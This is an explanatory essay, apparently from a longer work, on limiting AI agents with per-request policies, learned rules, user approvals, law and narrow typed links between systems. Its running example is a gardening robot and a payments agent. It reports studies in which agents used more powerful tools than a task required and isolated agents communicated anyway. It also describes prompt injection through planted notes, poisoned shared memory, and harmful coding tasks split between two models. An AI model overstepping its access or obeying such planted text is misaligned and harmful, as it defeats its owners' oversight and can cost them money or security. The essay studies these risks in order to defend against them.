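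People may also disagree about what the specification should be. If one parent wants a short lawn and the other wants clover for the bees, no rule about mowing height is right until they settle it. El-Mhamdi and colleagues suggest specifying a procedure for making the decision when nobody can specify the decision itself. Societies have done this by writing constitutions that set out how to change the law, though they never managed to write down the correct punishment for every crime. Changing the mowing height only when both parents agree is a very simple rule for a robot, even if they take months to agree.

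### Rules written for each request

Hand-written rules work badly for an agent that is meant to do whatever its user asks. The agent should send money if the user says "refund the person who paid me last week", but not if the user says "summarise my inbox". A fixed policy has to allow the transfer in both cases or neither. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, describe a system built mainly at Google that writes a new policy for each request.

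A language model writes the policy before the agent reads any outside material, as in Progent, the permission system described earlier. The model drafts a policy, checks it against a list of common faults and produces a final version, which a separate program enforces.

Progent's rules judge each tool call separately, whereas a Sapien policy describes whole sequences of calls. What the agent may do next can therefore depend on what it has already done and found. Suppose the owner says, "Buy the same tomato feed as last year." In slightly simplified notation, the policy might be:

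read_orders → *past*, then buy(item = a tomato feed in *past*, quantity = 1)

The robot must first read its old orders, which the program saves under the name *past*. The program then allows one purchase, which must be a tomato feed from that list, so the robot can't buy a garden gnome or a second bag. A list of permitted tools would have to allow any purchase the shop accepts.

Policies can also allow alternatives, repeat a step, or let two jobs proceed side by side while keeping the steps of each in order. The program tracks every position in the policy that the agent could have reached. It refuses a call that doesn't fit any of them and gives the agent the reason.

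Some requests don't contain enough information for a full policy. If the owner says "do the jobs on the list in the shed", the first policy allows only reading the list. Once the robot has read it, the language model writes the rest of the policy from its contents. A stranger who adds a job to the list can therefore get that job into the policy. Tiffany and colleagues accept this because the user chose to let the list determine the jobs.

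Other conditions depend on meaning, such as whether a message to the neighbours accurately describes which branch the owner wants to cut. Sapien can check such a condition by sending another model a yes-or-no question about the message. A trick that fools this model defeats only that condition, so the message still has to go to the right person.

Tiffany and colleagues tested Sapien with four recent models on AgentDojo and on Toolathlon, a benchmark of 108 longer jobs with more than 600 tools. They compared it with an agent that had no policy and with one that had a list of permitted tools, which a model also wrote for each request.

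The security test covered the worst case, in which an attacker already controlled the agent's model. An attack counted as blocked only if the policy ruled out every sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal.

| Attacks ruled out | No policy | List of permitted tools | Sapien |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, 949 attacks, four models | 0% | 83–87% | 93–95% |
| Toolathlon, 212 attacks, one model | 0% | 32% | 65% |

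The lists did badly on Toolathlon because the attacks there misused tools that the job needed. One attacker wanted to reroute a student's walk through construction zones. Removing the tool that writes the route would have stopped the job too.

When nobody was attacking, Sapien completed one to five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks than the agent without a policy. On Toolathlon, its success rate came within 4% of that agent's. A generated policy can be too strict because the model has to predict how the data will look, and the policy then enforces that prediction. In one failure, the policy required a booking at the "London Luxury Hotel", but the database called it "London Luxury". In another, the policy refused to update a rent "standing order" because the bank had stored it as a single payment.

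An agent could often recover from a refusal. On Toolathlon, it found an acceptable action within one retry in 84% of cases. Refusals were much rarer on AgentDojo, but they tended to block the one essential step in a task, and 11 of the 20 runs with a refusal failed.

Some policies were also too loose, for example by naming the folder an agent could write to but not the file. But such mistakes explain only 16% of the successful attacks on Toolathlon and under 2% of those on AgentDojo. Over 80% of the successful attacks on each benchmark depended on meaning, usually because the attack was in the content of a file or message that the agent was allowed to write. A better-written rule wouldn't have stopped those. For example, checking that the robot's message is going to the neighbours doesn't ensure that the message is true.

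The policy can also only be as precise as the request. "Sort out the garden" would produce a very broad policy, so the user as well as the model can get this kind of policy wrong. Writing the policies takes time. An average Toolathlon job took 679 seconds with Sapien and 548 without any policy. On AgentDojo's short jobs, the average was 66 to 144 seconds with Sapien, depending on the model, and 12 to 62 without. The delay hardly matters for a long job like pruning a hedge, but it would be irritating for a quick one like turning off the hose.

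### Rules learned from use

The maker could derive the rules from a log of what the robot has done instead of predicting what it will need. Most research on this concerns access rules for employees. In a test described in *Generation, Not Selection* (2026), a language model proposed rules from the access logs of two kinds of organisation, each with nine known rules. Over five runs, it recovered exact or approximate versions of 78% to 100% of the rules in a general IT setting and 56% to 100% in financial services. It granted fewer than 1% of the held-out requests that it should have refused.

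One of its mistakes is hard to avoid. The log contained 54 permitted requests that fitted both the true rule and a broader one, so there was no way to tell from the log which was correct. The robot's log has the same limitation. If the robot has bought only seeds and feed for a year, its orders fit both "seeds and feed" and "anything the shop sells", which would also allow it to buy the gnome.

Access rules are also harder to infer for larger systems. *Towards Harnessing the Power of LLMs for ABAC Policy Mining* (2025) found that ChatGPT and Gemini could infer compact, valid rules for small organisations. As the number of people and resources grew, the rules became less accurate and far too numerous.

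An agent's policy may have to keep changing as the agent works. *VEPA* (2026) lets a language model propose updates from records of the agent's work, but a program verifies each one and replays old cases before adopting it. An update has to fix a new failure without breaking something the policy already handles correctly. If the robot wrongly bought a gnome, a new rule against ornaments shouldn't stop it from buying bean poles.

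The log may also contain decisions that nobody thought about. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about the permissions they give agents. They warn that someone who keeps approving a request may be tired of being asked, and that permission systems shouldn't treat repeated approval as a stable preference. A system that learned from careless approvals would start approving the same request automatically.

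### Owners as rule-writers

Perhaps each family should write its own rules. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, argue that agents need permissions that individual users can set, because users' needs differ. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in how much freedom they gave their agents, while differences between kinds of work explained only 2.1%. A maker who sets one policy for every customer will probably annoy some and give others too little protection.

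Yan's main experiment suggests that owners won't necessarily do better. It involved 113 people without a software background. One group approved or refused every action, and another decided only the cases that a model referred to them. The third set four standing rules by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

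Everyone then supervised the same simulated day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying $12 travel insurance or reading recent bank transactions. People who wrote rules blocked about 40% of the seven, compared with 60% for those who decided every action and 54% for those helped by a model.

Yan found that 114 of their 140 rules were "ask" rules, which left them to decide each time whether the agent could act. When the agent asked about an action they had not requested, they approved it two-thirds of the time. Only 15 of the 148 unrequested actions that went through did so automatically under an "allow" rule.

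Some of these approvals may have been sensible, since a person can decide on the spot that travel insurance is a good idea. After Yan's correction for multiple comparisons, the difference from the model-assisted group could also be due to chance, and some of the rule-writers joined later, outside the random assignment. But the experiment gives little support to the hope that people will set firm limits if given a simple way to do so.

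Users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 97% of its permission requests, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. This figure doesn't measure how many requests they approve without reading, and most requests probably concern safe, routine commands. Hyrax, a software blog, reports more worrying figures from Anthropic's tests of dangerous commands. People caught 143 of 1,053 (13.6%). Their catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more requests. An automatic classifier caught 89%. Anthropic was explaining why it had made the classifier the default, so an independent test would be useful.

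Wu and colleagues asked more directly about approvals, and 64% of their 203 developers said they often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. For reading passwords and other sensitive files, 21% said this, and for using the internet or connected tools, 36% did. Developers who carefully checked the code an agent wrote were hardly more careful about its actions, as 61% of them often approved at least one kind without close review, compared with 67% of the rest.

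Developers who knew about the risks weren't more careful either. Among those aware of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who weren't. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much people used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear about more problems and approve more requests. These figures are self-reported and could be too high or too low.

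When user review fails, the approval requests are often the cause. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests a session. In 31, the request didn't show what the action would do. For example, a developer who approves "python3 setup.py" allows the agent to run whatever code that file contains.

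Salerno and colleagues recommend making the consequences of an action clearer, including whether the user can undo it. They also want users to be able to reject a whole approach, not just one action. An owner who won't let the robot cut the overhanging branch with its blades may not want it to try again with the saw.

### Access that nobody uses

People also tend to grant more access than is needed. Most of the figures come from human workers' accounts, which matter here because agents often act through them. Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026) covered 2.4 million workers and 3.6 billion permissions, and found that workers used only 4% of their permissions over 90 days. Nearly a third of workers could change or delete sensitive data. Oso sells access-control software, so it has a commercial interest in showing that workers have too much access.

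*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites similar findings for automated systems, which are closer to agents. In one study, 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on the code-hosting site GitHub had more access than they needed.

A company can't delete everything that went unused for 90 days, because it would lose seasonal tools such as the apple sprayer every winter. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* describes an attack on a coding agent that a read-only login would have prevented. But that login would also have blocked the user's next task, fixing a failing build, which requires write permission.

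An employee who can open the payroll file but never does causes no harm, but agents may be less likely to leave spare access alone. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) gave eleven models a choice of tools and measured how often they used a more powerful one than the job required. Six did so more than 30% of the time, including the small open model Qwen3-8B at 64.9%. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Many agents quickly switched to more powerful tools after a weaker one failed, so a robot whose order fails at the seed shop might try the hardware shop's account next.

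### Limits written into law

Lawmakers face the same problem of describing a task, and the European Union's AI Act uses two definitions. A system's "intended purpose" is the use its provider intends, including the context and conditions of use, as stated in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. A "general-purpose" model can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks, and other companies can build it into many kinds of product.

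The intended purpose largely determines whether a system counts as high-risk. Deciding whether a family gets a loan is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, but paying the family's gas bill isn't. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep logs, allow for human oversight and show that the system complies before they sell it.

Providers of general-purpose models have different duties. They must document the model, publish a summary of its training data and have a copyright policy. If the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, they must also test it for dangers and report serious incidents.

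El-Mhamdi and colleagues complain that the Act restricts some specialised systems more than general ones. A small firm whose only product ranks job applicants supports their point, since it has to meet all the high-risk requirements, while the developer of an ordinary general-purpose model doesn't. But those requirements depend on how a system is used, so a company that sells a general model for ranking applicants has to meet them too. In El-Mhamdi and colleagues' medical analogy, a general practitioner who operated on eyes would have to follow the eye surgeon's rules. A specialised spam filter, meanwhile, has almost no duties under the Act.

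The timing currently favours the specialised firm. The duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. The duties for high-risk systems were due a year later, but an amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as hiring and lending, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws already cover.

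The complaint is more convincing about who writes the limit. A provider can declare that its chatbot isn't intended for hiring, and a manager can still paste in forty CVs and ask for the best five. The manager's firm may then take on the high-risk duties, because it has changed the system's purpose. But the chatbot will still rank the CVs unless someone has built a check into the software.

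## Do separate systems stay separate?

Suppose every machine around the house has well-written limits and keeps to them. The gardening robot's camera shows when the house is empty, but the robot can't let anyone in. A delivery company's agent can open the side gate to leave a parcel but has no information about who is at home. A burglar who could use both machines could walk in while nobody was there.

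Testing the robot and the delivery agent separately wouldn't reveal this danger. Composition, the joining of several systems, can create abilities that none of them has alone. Software engineers had this problem long before AI agents existed. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) cites research from 1995 and 2003 on components that worked properly alone but conflicted when engineers joined them.

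Whether separate systems stay separate matters to the family because the savings from buying separate garden and payments machines depended on the assumption that breaking into one doesn't help with breaking into the other.

### Rules that need several things at once

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, turns examples like the burglar's into a small formal system. It has a set of abilities and a list of rules. Each rule has preconditions and results, and it fires only when all of its preconditions are present. The burglar needs just one rule:

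{knows the house is empty, can open the gate} → {unattended entry}

The closure of a set of abilities *A*, written cl(*A*), is everything that someone who starts with *A* can eventually reach. A program can compute it in three steps:

1. Start with the abilities in *A*.
2. Find every rule whose preconditions are all in the set, and add that rule's results to the set.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds nothing new.

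A set of abilities is safe if its closure contains no forbidden outcome. The only forbidden outcome here is unattended entry. The robot's closure contains only "knows the house is empty", because the rule for unattended entry also requires "can open the gate". The delivery agent's closure contains only "can open the gate". Each set is safe on its own, but the combined set is unsafe because its closure includes unattended entry.

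That example is also the whole proof of Spera's main theorem, that two safe sets can have an unsafe union. The theorem holds only if at least one rule has two or more preconditions. If every rule had a single precondition, anything the two machines could reach together, one of them could reach alone, so testing each machine separately would be enough.

Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is old. Logicians have long known that "and" rules behave like this, and security engineers have studied for decades how people combine harmless permissions into harmful ones. The theorem proves that a combination can be unsafe, but not that many are. Its practical importance depends partly on how common joint preconditions are.

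Spera examined 900 records of tasks that involved several tools, taken from two public benchmarks, and found at least one joint dependency in 42.6% of them (47.4% in one benchmark and 36.5% in the other). This suggests that joint dependencies are common, but it doesn't measure safety failures, since a joint dependency can be harmless, such as having to know both the fare and the visa rules before booking a flight. The figure also relies largely on an automatic rule for spotting dependencies in one of the benchmarks, and Spera hasn't finished repeating the count on two others. Spera works for Minerva CQ, a company with a provisional patent on the method, which is another reason to wait for those results.

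In Spera's formal system, removing an ability can never make a safe system unsafe, because fewer rules can fire. But the rules only cover harms that an agent needs certain abilities to cause, not harms that come from ignorance. For example, a gardening robot that doesn't know monkshood is poisonous has one ability fewer, which makes it more likely to plant monkshood beside a sandpit.

Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, also conclude that agents that are provably safe alone can be unsafe together. They further show that no method can determine, for every possible agent, whether that agent is safe even alone. They model an agent as a language model attached to a general-purpose computer, on which it can run any program. Such an agent could run a harmless program and then, if that program ever finishes, run a dangerous one. Predicting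 whether this agent is safe requires predicting whether the harmless program will finish, and computer scientists have proved that no method can do this for every program. Real computers have limited memory and time, so the question can be answered in principle, but answering it can take an impractical amount of computation.

This difficulty is serious for an agent that writes and runs its own code. It's less serious for a robot whose only tools are blades, a valve and access to one shop, because those tools can't run arbitrary programs and the robot's owner can list what they do. Narrow tools therefore make a combination of machines easier to check, and they also make each machine less harmful.

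### Misuse of two models together

The formal results don't show how much two real models gain from each other. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) made an early measurement in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*. They used 300 test cases to check whether someone could get language models to write programs with a deliberate security flaw.

| Models used | Success rate |
|---|---|
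| Llama 2 70B alone | 2.0% |
| Llama 2 70B alone, with the task split into parts | 3.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus alone | 0% |
| Both models, with the task split between them | 42.7% |

When given the whole task, Llama mostly complied but wasn't good enough at programming, while Claude was good enough but refused. Splitting the task barely helped when Llama did every part, so most of the gain came from using two models with different strengths. Combining them didn't require breaking Claude's safeguards, because the requests sent to Claude weren't harmful.

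The pair chosen for the table had the largest gain. Another open model, Mixtral 8x7B, succeeded 25.3% of the time alone and 31.3% with Claude's help. The exact rates are uncertain because GPT-4 graded the programs and a language model wrote the test questions. All of these models are also long outdated. But grading errors can't easily explain a jump from about 3% to 43%, and a jump that large undermines the idea that a developer can learn what a model contributes to harm by testing it alone.

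Later research has concentrated on defences. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) cites this experiment and proposes a way to compare safeguards against people who conceal what they are doing. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) explains why the problem is hard for a company that serves many customers. If the company can tell which requests belong to the same task, it can keep track of what it has already answered and stop before the task is complete. But people can spread their requests over identities that the company can't connect. If it groups too few requests, it misses the misuse, and if it groups too many, it blocks innocent customers whose unrelated questions look suspicious together. When honest and dishonest requests arrive in the same way, stronger protection necessarily blocks more honest people.

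This is easier for a family, because it knows which machines are its own and can look at the logs of the robot and the payments agent together. But it can't look at the logs of the delivery company's agent.

Combinations can also go wrong when nobody is trying to misuse them. *Delegated Misalignment* (2026) studied groups in which one model divides a job among other models, and found that individually safe models didn't reliably stay safe in this arrangement. Some of the resulting tool calls would have done real harm outside the test environment. A household coordinator that gives jobs to a robot and a payments agent has the same structure, so certifying each of the three products separately wouldn't show that they were safe together.

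### General ability from many narrow agents

Combining narrow systems can also produce breadth. Drexler proposes bounded services that each do a limited job, and he writes that a broad, extensible and integrated collection of them is itself general artificial intelligence. He doesn't regard this as an unwelcome side effect. Such a collection differs from the usual picture of general AI mainly because it needn't act as a single agent.

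Drexler pictures all possible tasks as a floor and each service as a tile that covers part of it. A new request goes to the nearest suitable tile. If no tile covers the request, the system turns to a slower service that uses more resources but can build a new tile. Enough small tiles can cover a floor of any size. A family that bought only narrow services to avoid having a general system could therefore end up with one if it bought enough of them and something connected them.

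In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind worry that a group of limited agents could, without anyone planning it, become able to do any task people routinely do. They call such a group "patchwork AGI". Their small-scale example is a group that can do the financial analysis for a report, although none of its agents can do it alone. One agent finds news and company filings, another extracts the figures, and a third writes and runs the code to analyse them. A coordinating agent assigns these jobs and combines the results.

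They expect cost to push companies in this direction. The best general model is too expensive for most jobs, so buyers have a reason to use cheap specialised agents and a program that sends each request to the right one. Standard protocols, common formats that let agents find and use each other's services, make it cheaper to connect them. People might fill some of the gaps, for instance by doing physical jobs that the agents can't.

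General ability could then arrive gradually, or suddenly if someone introduced a better coordinator. It might also go unnoticed, because there would be no single new model to test. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups of systems that regularly solve problems no member can solve alone, across a wide range of subjects.

This is a hypothesis about a future network of agents. Single models may become general first, and the gaps in them that Tomašev and colleagues pointed to in 2025 have since narrowed. But a household can have a smaller version of the problem, such as two machines that can together rob the house, well before anyone builds a patchwork that can do everything.

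Tomašev and colleagues also give a good argument for keeping systems separate. The process inside a large model is hard to inspect, but messages between agents pass through ordinary software, which can record, delay or block them. A group of agents might therefore be easier to govern than one general agent, but only if the overseer knows about every link between them.

### How a garden robot gets connected to a bank account

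The family has good reason to let the robot message the payments agent, because the robot's reports of its water use could reveal a leaking valve. But if the robot can send ordinary sentences, whoever wrote the note on the shed can send the payments agent a message through it, such as a convincing paragraph about an overdue bill. The payments agent would then become a confused deputy, using its bank login on behalf of someone who doesn't have one.

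The robot's involvement might even make the request more persuasive. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026) describes earlier research in which an attacker's request seemed more credible to a coordinating agent after another agent had passed it on. Its own experiments measured how often an agent that could answer a question correctly alone switched to the attacker's wrong answer after receiving a forged record. When the sub-agents, which take on delegated work, were about as capable as the main model, this happened in 0 of 180, 1 of 180 and 11 of 540 cases. With weaker sub-agents, it happened in 20 of 180, 44 of 180 and 553 of 900.

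These failures were wrong answers to questions rather than stolen payments. The difference between 2% and 61% in the largest comparison still matters, especially since companies save money by giving routine work to small models. A household couldn't judge its system by its best model if a cheaper one handled some of the messages.

Two machines can also influence each other through shared memory, without sending any messages. Suppose they both keep notes in one household file. The robot reads a forged label and writes down that the gas company has a new account number. Three weeks later, the payments agent looks up "gas" and finds the note. By then, someone may have removed the label. Tomašev and colleagues warn about poisoned entries in shared databases because any agent that retrieves one may trust it. Data tracking like that in CaMeL and FIDES could mark the note as coming from the garden,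 but only if the file stored the mark with the text.

Shared accounts are easier to overlook because each machine may seem to have only what it needs. The robot might use the family's email account to read order confirmations from the seed shop. If the bank resets forgotten passwords by email, and the robot can open the bank's website, two rules matter:

{can read the family's email, can open the bank's website} → {bank login}

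{bank login} → {can move money}

The first round of the closure calculation adds the bank login, and the next adds the power to move money, even though nobody gave the robot permission to use the bank. If the bank also requires a code from a parent's phone, the robot can't meet that precondition. But if someone later lets the robot read the phone's messages to check when a delivery is due, it can get the code and move money again.

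Machines that share no messages, files or accounts may still run on the same base model. A trick that fools the robot might then fool the payments agent, and an attacker could buy the same kind of robot and practise at home. Jones and colleagues cite research from 2022 suggesting that different models tend to fail in the same cases, and that this matters more when people use them together. Two copies of one model presumably have even more failures in common. The family might not know that it has two copies, even if it bought from two brands, because so many agent products run on the same few models.

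The owner can undo the separation more completely than any of these links can. Carrying information from one machine to the other is tedious, so a parent might install a household assistant and give it the logins for both. The assistant would find the leaking valve, but it would also read the notes on the shed and hold the bank login. The robot and the payments agent would still be separate products with their own limits, but the family would have recreated the joint machine by adding the assistant.

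In that case, each maker has limited its own product and may not know that the family has connected it to the other. Reid and colleagues describe the equivalent problem for companies, where failures can arise between agents, beyond the reach of any single organisation's controls. A company that runs every agent itself can change any of them, but one that deals with other companies' agents has to rely on shared rules, which may not exist on the open internet. A family owns its machines but usually can't change how they work, so it's in a weaker position than the company that runs every agent itself.

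Isolation can also fail when no owner has connected the systems. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated with one another although OpenAI had meant to isolate them.

### What a link costs

In the earlier example, which used invented figures, an attacker had a 5% chance of taking over the garden machine (a £1,000 loss) and a 0.5% chance of taking over the payments agent directly (a £50,000 loss). The expected loss was £300 a year for two unconnected machines and about £2,792 for one joint machine.

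Now let *q* be the probability that an attacker who has taken over the robot can use it to take over the payments agent. The payments agent escapes only if the direct attack fails, which has a probability of 0.995, and no attack arrives through the robot, which has a probability of 1 − 0.05*q*. The expected yearly loss is therefore

0.05 × £1,000 + [1 − 0.995 × (1 − 0.05*q*)] × £50,000 = £300 + £2,487.50 × *q*.

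| Chance that a compromised robot compromises the payments agent | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|
| 0 | £300 |
| 0.02 | £350 |
| 0.2 | £798 |
| 0.5 | £1,544 |
| 1 | £2,788 |
| One joint machine, for comparison | £2,792 |

The loss rises linearly with *q*, so if one robot takeover in five spreads to the payments agent, the family loses about a fifth of what it gained by separating the machines. At *q* = 1, it loses nearly all of that gain. About £5 remains because the link in this example works in only one direction, so attacks that start with a forged bill still can't reach the garden.

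An imperfect separation can therefore still be worth having, but the family doesn't know *q*. If it were as high as the 61% in the largest comparison with weaker sub-agents, the loss would be about £1,830 a year, and at 2% it would be about £350. Those experiments weren't about payments, so the family can't use them to choose a figure, but they suggest that *q* could vary widely with the models it buys.

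A shared base model affects the household differently. Suppose the two machines are unlinked and each is as likely to be fooled as before, but anything that fools the payments agent also fools the robot in the same year. The expected loss from separate attacks is still £300, but the chance that an attacker controls both machines in one year rises from 0.05 × 0.005 = 0.025% to 0.5%. This raises the expected cost of crimes that require both machines. For the £100,000 burglary in the earlier calculation, it rises from £25 a year to £500.

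### Keeping the links narrow

The family can use the water readings without letting the robot send sentences. They could let it send only a single whole number from 0 to 10,000 once a month, which the payments agent's program treats as litres. Engineers call this a typed message, because the receiving program accepts only one type of data.

Such a number carries about as much information as 13 yes-or-no answers. A British bank account has a six-digit sort code and an eight-digit account number, which together need about 47. An attacker would have to falsify the readings for four months to send those digits. Even then, the payments agent's program would compare them with the water bill instead of paying anyone. The attacker could still hide a leak or cause a false alarm. The family would also lose some useful messages, such as a report that the valve has started to hiss.

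The evidence for typed messages comes mostly from how they work, not from experiments on pairs of agents. The tests of FIDES left out its yes-or-no restriction, and Reid and colleagues didn't measure the effect of fixed formats. Tomašev and colleagues propose, but haven't tested, something similar on a larger scale, with barriers between groups of agents and a monitored gateway for requests that cross them. Typed messages still seem the most dependable of the available measures, because a program that accepts only a number can't be influenced by clever wording.

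Typed messages don't stop the burglar, who doesn't need the robot and the delivery agent to exchange messages. The family could check for this risk by putting the abilities of all its machines into one set and computing the closure. Spera proves that a group is unsafe exactly when its combined abilities include a minimal unsafe set, meaning a dangerous combination that would become safe if any one item were missing. This suggests fixing the problem by removing one item. For example, the delivery agent could keep its parcel round but need a parent's approval to open the gate.

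Ten machines can form 1,013 different groups of two or more. If the closure of all ten together is safe, the family doesn't have to check the smaller groups, because none of them can reach anything that the full set can't. Computing the closure is also fast, since the time grows roughly in proportion to the total length of the rules.

Writing the rules is much harder. Someone has to realise that a robot can reveal an empty house when it stops ordering bird seed, or the check will approve the combination. The check also assumes that the machines pool everything they can do, so it would wrongly reject the robot and the delivery agent even if nobody could use them together. And the delivery company may not tell its customers everything its agent can do.

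Spera's experiments don't show how well such a check would work in a home. They tested a planning program that waits until every precondition of a rule is present, and it never acted too early. But the mathematics guarantees this result, so the experiments only confirmed that the program was written correctly. Spera lists a trial in a working system as future research.

Using a different base model for each machine should make it less likely that one trick fools both. Different models would also help when safeguards are layered. Tomašev and colleagues note that several imperfect safeguards add up to a robust system if their failures are largely unrelated. A guard that runs on the same model as the robot may therefore miss the text that fooled the robot.

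However, different models aren't safer in every respect. The success rates that Jones and colleagues found for pairs came from models with complementary strengths, which two copies of the same model would not have offered a misuser. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* suggests that adding a different but weaker model can make a system much easier to mislead. Tomašev and colleagues also think that copies of one model might have fewer conflicting aims. For a family worried about outsiders, two different models of similar strength are probably the better choice, but none of these studies compared them with two copies of one model in the same home.

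The family could also have the robot report to a parent, who would decide whether to pass anything on to the payments agent. A parent isn't vulnerable to the same tricks as a language model, but may get bored and miss things. In Anthropic's tests, people caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands. If a parent did equally badly, *q* would fall from 0.2 to about 0.17, and the expected loss only from £798 to £730. A parent who caught 90% would reduce the expected loss to £350.

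How well a person checks requests probably depends heavily on how many there are. People in Anthropic's tests did worse as requests accumulated, and Tomašev and colleagues warn that a busy group of agents could produce too many for people to verify. A household can avoid that by sending routine readings as typed numbers and asking the parent to check only unusual cases, such as a new payee. The parent also needs information that didn't come from either machine. If the robot reports that the gas company has changed its account number, the parent can check by ringing the phone number on an old bill.
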